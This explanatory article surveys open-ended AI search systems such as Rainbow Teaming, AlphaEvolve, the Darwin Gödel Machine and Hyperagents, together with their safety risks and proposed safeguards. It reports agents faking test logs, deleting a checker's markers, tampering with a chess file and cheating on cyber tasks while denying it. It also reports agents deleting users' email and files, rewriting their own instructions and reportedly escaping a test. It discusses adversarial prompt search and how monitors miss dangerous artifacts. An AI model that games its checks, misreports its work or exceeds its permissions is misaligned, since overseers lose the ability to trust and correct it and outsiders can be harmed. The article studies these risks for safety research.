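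The prompt that scored 83.9% was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Reading it wouldn't teach anyone much about mathematics or help them guess the next successful prompt. A search can therefore find something new and useful that is barely learnable for a human observer.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* looks for requests that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, so that developers can retrain it. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), from Meta, University College London and Oxford, used quality-diversity search because developers need to know about many kinds of failure, not just the worst one.

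The archive is a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of request along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The program takes a stored prompt, picks a different cell, usually one with a weak prompt, and has a language model rewrite the stored prompt to fit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer.

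The judge compares answers because a score on a fixed scale eventually reaches its maximum and can't show further improvement. The program also rejects rewrites that are too similar to the original. Removing that filter raised the share of prompts that worked from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike, so the search was less informative despite its higher success rate.

Samvelyan and colleagues then ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta, and trained it to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the prompts from the other three, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts drew unsafe answers. This is a better guide to how well the model would withstand a persistent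 attacker, who would also adapt to the retraining. The researchers expect further rounds of search and retraining to help.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolve computer programs that construct mathematical objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that many elegant objects have short descriptions in code. Searching among programs can therefore avoid many messy near-solutions.

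FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying in a line. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49, the previous record for general number systems.

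People give AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an automatic scorer. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up each of their 67 problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The system works best when small improvements to a program produce small improvements in its score, and it sometimes struggles when they don't.

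### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the recipe to coding agents that edit their own code. Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia built it with the company Sakana AI, outside DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

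Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and working methods. Agents can rewrite the code but not the model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The first agent could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files. From there, the system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
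2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200. Any agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had learned to replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

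Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot figures below come from a 50-task sample, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

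The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent. A version that always built on the best agent also did worse than the full system. In the full system, scores dropped twice along the lineage that led to the winning agent. These results support Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones, and they come from a task of practical value.

Self-modification mattered less. When the first agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So nearly two-thirds of the gain was possible without agents that get better at improving themselves. The SWE-bench score comes from a single run. Three full runs on the Polyglot sample averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on Polyglot are probably not just luck.

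Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, code evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the first agent's code when run with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues had also deliberately made the first agent simple, which left obvious features to add. The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent that SWE-bench's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

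### How agents gamed the measure

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that never ran their software tests but wrote a fake log in which every test passed. The log became part of the text the agents were working from (their context), so they later treated their changes as tested. The model tended to invent tool results like this when its context was very long. Sakana AI calls this hacking the reward function, but the fake log mainly misled the agents themselves, since SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code.

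The follow-up experiment produced a clearer case of specification gaming, or scoring well on the stated measure without doing what was intended. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these invented tool results. Their software inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model wrote the markers itself, it was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2.

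One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker detected none because there were no markers for the model to copy.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. When they left it visible, this kind of gaming happened more often. They caught the deletion because the archive records every change to every agent, and one short edit is easy to read. Reviewing thousands of long edits this way would be much harder.

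### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks will also get better at reprogramming itself. Getting better at poetry wouldn't give it that advantage. People wrote the step for choosing what to change next, and the agents can't edit it.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores agents partly by how well their descendants do. *Hyperagents* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a Meta project by some of the same researchers, tests self-modification outside coding. A hyperagent is one program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code.

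The researchers tried hyperagents on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores from five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
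| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without an archive or an editable meta agent. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but they didn't need to be adapted by hand. The starting score of 0 on paper decisions is misleading, because the agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Even random guesses in the right format would have got some right, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

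One experiment tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new subject. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve a simple agent for grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the grader's accuracy had risen from 0 to 0.620, while with the original meta agent it stayed at 0. The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked, which help with almost any task.

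This is evidence of a better improvement procedure, though again part of the gain came from getting the answer format right. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the final level. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

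### How close is this to endless discovery?

None of these teams measured whether its system's artifacts stayed novel and learnable to an observer, as the 2024 definition requires. A search guided by a fixed score is unlikely to keep producing such artifacts for long. Once an agent solves every SWE-bench task, the benchmark can't identify a better one. Rainbow Teaming's grid has only 100 cells, although retraining the target model gives the search a new problem to solve.

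Searches can also stall long before reaching the maximum score. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the language model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in all but three runs. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

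On the mathematical problems, much of the late progress came only from tuning the programs' numerical settings. The researchers took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted these settings with a standard optimisation method, using 24 tries for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's best score. Each run lasted only 100 steps, so longer searches with stronger models may behave differently.

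A program's score can also rise while the program gets worse. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored solutions to programming-contest problems on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system's score on the public tests improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

One remedy, proposed in both self-modification papers, is to let the tasks change along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses. Hyperagents also suggests letting agents revise how the system evaluates them, but its experiments kept the evaluation fixed, partly for safety. The agent that deleted the markers defeated the checking code without having access to it.

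## What can go wrong when a system sets its own tasks?

A Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted the markers its checker relied on. People had chosen the task and written the scoring rule, so they could compare the result with what they had intended. If a system invents its own tasks and judges its own attempts, people have fewer chances to notice such a trick.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, gave what they believed was the first account of how open-ended search affects AI safety. They distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the incentives built into the algorithm, and the incentives a trained agent ends up following. In ordinary machine learning, the algorithm's incentive is usually a direct translation of the designer's objective, such as accuracy for a classifier. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions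 will lead to good results. Evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced intelligent people whose own incentives also lead them to overeat and use birth control.

Hughes and colleagues accept all seven problems in the table below in some form and describe solutions to them as "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, developed the concerns further.

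| Problem | In the 2020 paper? | What later papers added | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks go out of date | Yes, as the difficulty of predicting results from starting conditions | Sheth and colleagues: a formula for failed certification | Forecast |
| Scoring errors | Yes | Sheth and colleagues: outputs that mislead human evaluators over time | Demonstrated on tasks that people set |
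| Learning the wrong goal | Yes | Sheth and colleagues: alignment that lapses as the system changes | Demonstrated in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Loss of human understanding | Yes, for newly invented network designs | Hughes and colleagues: the system stops being open-ended for people | Early signs in mathematics |
| Loss of direction | Yes | Hughes and colleagues: searches that get lost in useless detail | Forecast |
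| Dangerous discoveries and actions | Yes | Hughes and colleagues: greater danger when a system acts immediately | Demonstrated on tasks that people set |
| Safe parts that interact badly | Only in general terms | Hughes and colleagues: open-ended systems that stall each other | Demonstrated in teams of agents on tasks that people set |

Sheth and colleagues also warn that long searches are expensive and may find nothing. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. They also worry about who is responsible for results that nobody designed, and that large amounts of AI output could gradually change what people value.

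### Safety checks that go out of date

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict. A one-time safety test is like an observer who has stopped learning, because it reflects only what the testers knew that day. Sheth and colleagues express the problem in terms of estimated risk. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and M_t what the observer has learned from the first t artifacts. Then

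R_t(A_T) = E[h(A_T) | M_t]

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no more than a limit ε. Certification fails if

∃ t < t′ < t*: R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose a system writes a new software tool every day, and a tool passes testing if its estimated risk of destroying someone's data is at most 2%. After ten tools, the testers estimate the risk at 1% for tool 11 and 5% for tool 50. Tool 11 passes, but this doesn't mean tool 50 is safe.

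But both estimates in the formula date from day 10, so the testers already expect tool 50 to be too risky and can plan another check before it arrives. It is more dangerous if they also estimate a risk of 0.01 for tool 50, but the true risk is 0.05 because the tool works in a way they have never seen. Both estimates are then below the limit, so the formula shows no failure. To cover this case, the formula would have to compare the testers' estimate with the true risk.

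Open-endedness also doesn't imply failed certification. A system could write increasingly strange poems without harming anyone, and a car whose brakes are wearing out satisfies the formula without any novelty. The argument must also assume that some of the artifacts people can't predict will be more harmful than the ones they can. This is plausible for a system that makes scientific discoveries. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a parallel formula about human values, which they say doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

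The best reply is that an open-ended system must also be learnable. Testers who keep watching get better at predicting any given artifact, so they can repeat their checks. But the definition doesn't guarantee that they will keep up. Suppose their error on artifact T after seeing t artifacts is T − t/2. Later artifacts are harder to predict and watching longer always helps, so the system meets both conditions of the definition. Yet the error on the next artifact rises from 6 after ten artifacts to 51 after a hundred.

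Experiments are needed to determine how unpredictable real systems are. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. They found the evidence from biology mixed and knew of only preliminary work on evolutionary algorithms, none of it about safety.

Sheth and colleagues illustrate unpredictability with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. One user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condenses it discarded the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user couldn't stop it remotely. The failure came from a lost instruction on a task that a person had set, not from an accumulation of novelty.

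### Mistakes that the task setter and the judge share

In a practice loop like SIMA 2's, one model sets tasks and another scores the attempts. Suppose the scoring model can't distinguish, in a video, a locked door from one that is only closed. An agent told to lock doors then gets full marks for closing them, and training strengthens the habit. Because the high scores suggest that the agent has mastered locks, the task-setting model assigns something else, and the agent loses the practice that might have exposed the mistake.

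A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same failures as the first. If the judge misses 10% of failures and an independent checker also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the two models come from the same family and miss exactly the same failures, 10% still get through. We can't tell from SIMA 2's published scores how serious this problem is, because in two of its three experiments the model that trained the agent also scored its final attempts.

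The evidence that agents exploit scoring errors when they can is much stronger. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

Newer models still cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. The strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches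 towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more after receiving warnings.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can also be unreliable. It instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

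Published rates of cheating are hard to compare for the same reason. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but it warned that its search tool may have missed others. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cyber benchmark. That is a share of all logs, whereas his 37.1% is a share of passes, and the two studies didn't test the same models.

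The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating here includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

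These low rates are encouraging, but Gray Swan tests finished agents on scenarios written by its own researchers. It doesn't test self-generated curricula, in which an agent keeps training after it finds a trick, so cheating can become more common. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts at hard tasks, and the judge passes every cheat but only 10% of honest attempts. If the agent learns to imitate its passing attempts and its honest skill doesn't improve, it will cheat in about 7% of attempts after one round of training, 45% after two and 89% after three. A judge that caught the cheats would lower the rate instead, so the outcome depends far more on the judge than on the starting rate.

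### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if every score is correct. Suppose an agent practises finding objects in generated worlds, and the task setter usually picks targets that stand out. Walking to the most noticeable object then usually earns full marks, so the agent may learn to do that instead of finding the object named in the task. If a later task is to find a grey key lying beside a bright red ball, such an agent would navigate well but go to the ball.

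Researchers showed in 2022 that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can fail in this way. It is unclear whether a self-generated curriculum makes such failures more or less likely. Varied tasks should help, because a rule like "find the noticeable object" soon stops working. But biases in the task setter could create a pattern across millions of tasks. An agent could then learn a goal that matches the intended one only while that pattern holds, and the two could suddenly diverge if the biases changed.

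Some curriculum methods would ignore tasks on which the agent always fails. One method described earlier scores a task as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. If the agent goes to the red ball every time, p is 0 and so is the task's score. The common estimate of regret, the agent's best score so far minus its expected score, is also zero. Exact regret would show that the task is worth practising, since a better policy could find the key, but a training program can rarely calculate it.

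A scoring error can also give a system the wrong goal. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A self-training agent that learned to fool its judge might also cheat outside its practice tasks.

Goals can also drift after training. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. Its user noticed the change two weeks later. The agent's neural network had not changed, but an evaluation of the agent under its original instructions would no longer have described how it behaved.

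Ecoffet and colleagues, however, point out that evolution rewarded reproduction, yet much of what people value, including justice, creativity and love, depends on not pursuing reproduction single-mindedly. If an open-ended search produces intelligent agents, its designers might likewise want those agents to outgrow the search's incentives.

This shows that departing from the training incentive isn't always bad, but it gives little reason to expect a good result, because people judge human values by human standards and so naturally approve of them. Ecoffet and colleagues also discuss the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue a trivial goal. They suggest that capable agents might be more likely to reach shared moral conclusions if objective moral truths exist, but philosophers disagree about whether they do.

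### Results that people no longer understand

As a system's artifacts become more complicated, people may no longer be able to tell which ones are dangerous. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system also stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it, so developers who want open-endedness have some reason to solve this problem.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because a company may still see useful results long after its staff can no longer judge the risks. Specialists have already struggled to read some AI-written proofs, but mathematicians can fall back on proof checkers. No similar program can certify that a new chemical is harmless.

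Ecoffet and colleagues expected that new kinds of neural network invented by a system would be hard to understand, because methods for interpreting networks often need manual work and suit specific designs. They compared understanding an invented design to reverse-engineering the brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed.

Sheth and colleagues add that people may be unable to trace how a result came about. Small changes early in a search can have large effects later, so changing one factor and comparing outcomes may not reveal a cause. They also argue that a search without a fixed objective is hard to reproduce. This is fair for an agent learning on the live internet, which will have changed by the time anyone repeats the run. It is less convincing for a search in a simulator, where developers can save every random choice and replay the entire search.

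### No fixed objective to correct

If a robot rewarded for speed keeps falling over, its designers can add a penalty for falling. A fully open-ended search may have no reward to adjust, in which case its designers can change only the conditions under which it runs. Ecoffet and colleagues compare these designers to people who regulate an economy or allocate research funding.

Indirect control of living systems can work or fail badly. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the intended problem. Breeders choose which animals reproduce in every generation, whereas people lost control of the toads after releasing them. This suggests that an open-ended search is easier to steer if people can keep intervening, although evidence from animals may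 not carry over to software.

Hughes and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to steer an open-ended system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness. They also expect an unguided search of a very large field to lose direction and produce, for instance, obscure theorems or useless proteins. This would hurt no one, but it would waste money, so developers have a commercial reason to work on the problem.

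Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI poses qualitatively different safety problems, and the missing objective is central to their claim. Rohin Shah had taken the opposite view when discussing the 2020 paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*. He expected open-ended AI to require safety work very similar to that for advanced reinforcement learning, with "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved."

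So far the evidence favours Shah. POET has a score for walking, AlphaEvolve has a program that rates each solution, and SIMA 2 has a written rubric. Most of the documented failures in such systems are the familiar kind, in which an agent exploits an imperfect score. A system with no fixed objective might fail in new ways, but nobody has yet built one at scale.

### Dangerous discoveries and harmful exploration

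A search that selects only for novelty can find poisons as well as medicines. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between discovery and safety with two imaginary societies. In one, researchers study whatever they like and share everything, so they discover a great deal, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what people study and share, which is safer but slows progress. Rainbow Teaming is a small real example of dual use. Its archive of prompts that draw unsafe answers helps developers retrain a model, but it would also help an attacker.

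Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding good results without ever trying catastrophic ones. In a simple version, a robot would have to find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever hitting a wall. This is difficult because to find new movements, the robot has to go where it has no experience, which is also where it is worst at predicting collisions.

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought that open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, so they expected many of the near-term risks to come from agents that trained in simulation, where collisions do no damage, and then failed outside it. This still applies to robots but not to software agents, which can explore the internet cheaply. Hughes and colleagues propose the internet as a rich source of training tasks.

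Agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models have already taken unapproved actions online during UK safety tests, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the models attacked "real people and organizations". According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

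These cases show that an attempt to get a better score can harm outsiders, but people had set the tasks, so the cases don't show what an agent would do with goals of its own. A self-directed agent would also try many more unfamiliar actions, and its developers would know less about which ones to block in advance.

### Safe parts that interact badly

Hughes and colleagues warn that a combination of people and AI systems can be unsafe even if each part is safe. Two open-ended systems might interfere with each other until neither produces anything new. A society that relied on them for solutions would then be less able to deal with new dangers. Sheth and colleagues add that several agents with harmless individual incentives could settle into a harmful pattern of behaviour.

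The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

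The effect carried over to other problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

People set these tasks, and a third of the agents cheated on their own in the first round when they learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Still, the experiments show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will cheat together. Many open-ended systems keep an archive that later agents build on. If those agents can read earlier solutions, the archive could spread a trick in the same way, though Vaid didn't test this.

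Interactions between agents can be beneficial, but agents can also coordinate to cheat. Some researchers argue that groups of agents will come to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination in a controlled setting doesn't show that a group will be safe over a long period with fewer constraints.

Hughes and colleagues suspect that some of these problems cannot be foreseen, and that society can solve them only as they arise. This is hard to reconcile with treating solutions as a minimum specification, because nobody can check in advance that a system meets it. At most, developers can check that they can notice a new problem and respond before it does serious damage.

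### Must safety, speed and novelty compete?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI can't maximise safety, speed and novelty together. Safety means respecting constraints and avoiding harm, speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, and novelty is how original those artifacts are. The researchers call the trade-off structural and, at their strongest, say that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", but they offer no proof.

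Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launching. Its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. OpenClaw grew faster than its security improved, but this one case doesn't establish that a more careful project would have had to grow more slowly or offer less variety.

A safety rule shrinks the set of artifacts that a system may produce, so it can lower the maximum novelty of those artifacts but can't raise it. The maximum stays the same if the rule doesn't forbid the most novel artifacts.

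A shortage of reviewers could also force a trade-off between how many artifacts a system produces and how unfamiliar they are. Suppose a laboratory has 40 hours of reviewing time a day, and its system produces ten artifacts a day that take two hours each to check. The system could produce twice as many, or make them so unfamiliar that each takes four hours, and the reviewers could still check everything. If it did both, they would need 80 hours, and half the work would go unchecked. More reviewers or better tools would raise this limit, so it isn't a permanent property of open-endedness.

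The strongest version of the claim is therefore an assertion, and it is probably false, because a badly designed system can improve in all three respects at once. Sheth and colleagues draw more modest practical advice from it. They want developers to decide openly how much novelty and speed to accept in each use, with more freedom for games than for drug discovery.

### Does varied practice make agents safer?

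Some researchers see open-ended methods mainly as a way to make AI more reliable. An agent that has practised in thousands of settings should be less likely to fail in a new one. ACCEL's results support this, since its agents coped with mazes far larger than any in their training. Rainbow Teaming used an open-ended search to find weaknesses that developers could then fix.

Sheth and colleagues accept these benefits but argue that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system moves beyond the conditions it was tested in. Existing results partly support this. Retraining a model on Rainbow Teaming's prompts didn't protect it from many of the prompts that a new search found, and self-play left Go programs vulnerable to simple strategies.

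Varied practice also protects only against failures that the judge can recognise. An agent that has learned to lock doors in a thousand buildings is more dependable than one that has practised in a single house. But if the judge can't tell a locked door from one that only looks locked, the agent may learn to make doors look locked, and practising in more buildings will make it more reliable at this and harder to catch.

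## What safeguards have been proposed, and which were used?

Hughes et al. and Sheth et al. suggest many ways to make open-ended AI safer, but neither paper tests any of them. Sheth et al. describe their proposals as research directions, not complete solutions. The most relevant experiment is in a separate 2025 study of whether an automatically chosen curriculum can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal.

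### Helping people understand and steer

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways to keep people learning from each artifact. One is to inspect the system's neural network to work out what it is doing. With current methods, this takes a lot of work, which researchers would have to repeat in every field the system enters. Language models might automate the work, but their explanations would have to improve as fast as the artifacts became more complicated. The other is to build systems that teach. A developer could train a model to report what it has learned, or have two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

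The definition of open-endedness suggests a test of such explanations. If an explanation works, people who have read it should predict the system's later artifacts better than people who haven't. But someone could predict a program's ordinary behaviour very well and still miss a rare, dangerous exception.

People who understand the artifacts can also steer the search. In Picbreeder, an early example that both papers cite, visitors to a website evolved pictures together by choosing which ones to develop further. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could similarly decide which artifacts a system may build on, and step in when they see something unsafe. This becomes impractical when a system produces more artifacts than people can review. Hughes and colleagues therefore say that a complete solution must alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. The system, or a monitor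 attached to it, then has to judge which artifacts are important.

### Staying close to what is known to be safe

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting exploration to a region around behaviour already known to be safe. If S is the set of safe behaviours and d measures the difference between two behaviours, the system may try x only if

min d(x, s) ≤ ε, over all s in S

A robot that can safely carry a cup at walking pace might be allowed to go 5% faster, but not to run. Related methods from reinforcement learning estimate how uncertain a safety prediction is and reject actions that might be unsafe. Hughes and colleagues also mention penalties for side effects.

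Choosing d is difficult. Ethanol and methanol, for example, are similar molecules, but a small drink of methanol can blind you. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate novelty and risk in fields without an obvious measure, but safety would then depend on how accurate those estimates are. The region can also move if every behaviour that passes a test joins S, so ten small steps can take the system up to 10ε from where it started.

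### A novelty budget at work

A budget limits how much each artifact may differ from the previous one and how much more complex it may be. Sheth and colleagues intend this to keep changes slow enough for people to follow.

Suppose a system keeps rewriting a program that frees disk space by deleting old temporary files. Its developers measure novelty by the number of changed lines and allow 20 per version. The system proposes four changes:

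| Proposed change | Lines changed | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old log files | 12 | Frees 5 GB more | Allowed |
| Delete every file that nobody has opened for a year | 80 | Destroys the only copies of some records | Blocked |
| Replace duplicate files with links to a single copy | 90 | Frees 160 GB more and loses nothing | Blocked |
| Treat the whole disk as the temporary folder | 1 | Destroys everything | Allowed |

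The line limit blocks a harmful change, but it also blocks the most useful one. Raising it to 90 lines would allow both, and no limit could allow only the useful change, because the harmful one is smaller. The worst change is a single line, so it passes under any limit.

The system could still reach either blocked version gradually, the harmful one in at least four steps and the useful one in at least five. The extra steps give reviewers more chances to notice the danger, which is the main benefit of a budget. However, a half-finished version of the useful change may not free any extra space, so a search that keeps only improvements would discard it. An archive that also keeps weaker versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would make both the useful and the harmful change easier to reach.

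### Written rules

A rule such as "never delete the only copy of a file" would do better here because it forbids the two harmful changes and permits the useful one. Sheth and colleagues suggest giving a language model a list of principles that the system must never violate and having the model reason about whether each artifact complies. They cite evidence that models can do this well when they can reason at sufficient length.

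They also accept that rules can't cover every kind of harm. Somebody has to think of the rule first, and the checking model has to detect a violation. It might approve a program that moves files to another server and miss that the server erases its contents every month. Where the rule is stored also matters, as the OpenClaw agent's lost instruction showed. A separate checker that the agent can't edit would avoid that failure.

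### Oversight and tests that keep changing

Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight to handle large numbers of artifacts. A monitor that needs little compute screens every artifact and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model or a person. Suppose a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day, ten of them dangerous. If the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous artifacts and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers have about 109 cases to examine, and the monitor misses one dangerous artifact.

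If the system then moves into unfamiliar territory, the monitor might catch only five of the ten dangerous artifacts. Reviewers would still receive about 105 cases, so they would be unlikely to notice the change from their workload. This is why Sheth and colleagues want overseers that learn alongside the system they watch, possibly open-ended themselves. They also want developers to keep updating the goals and human preferences used in training. But an overseer that keeps changing also needs checking, because it could gradually learn to accept artifacts it should reject.

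Hughes and colleagues similarly want society's safety measures to grow stronger with each failure, supported by monitoring, rapid coordination and governments that can change their rules quickly. This can work for a faulty program that someone can switch off, but it is a poor plan for a failure that does irreversible damage the first time. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting what a system can do outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, until oversight improves.

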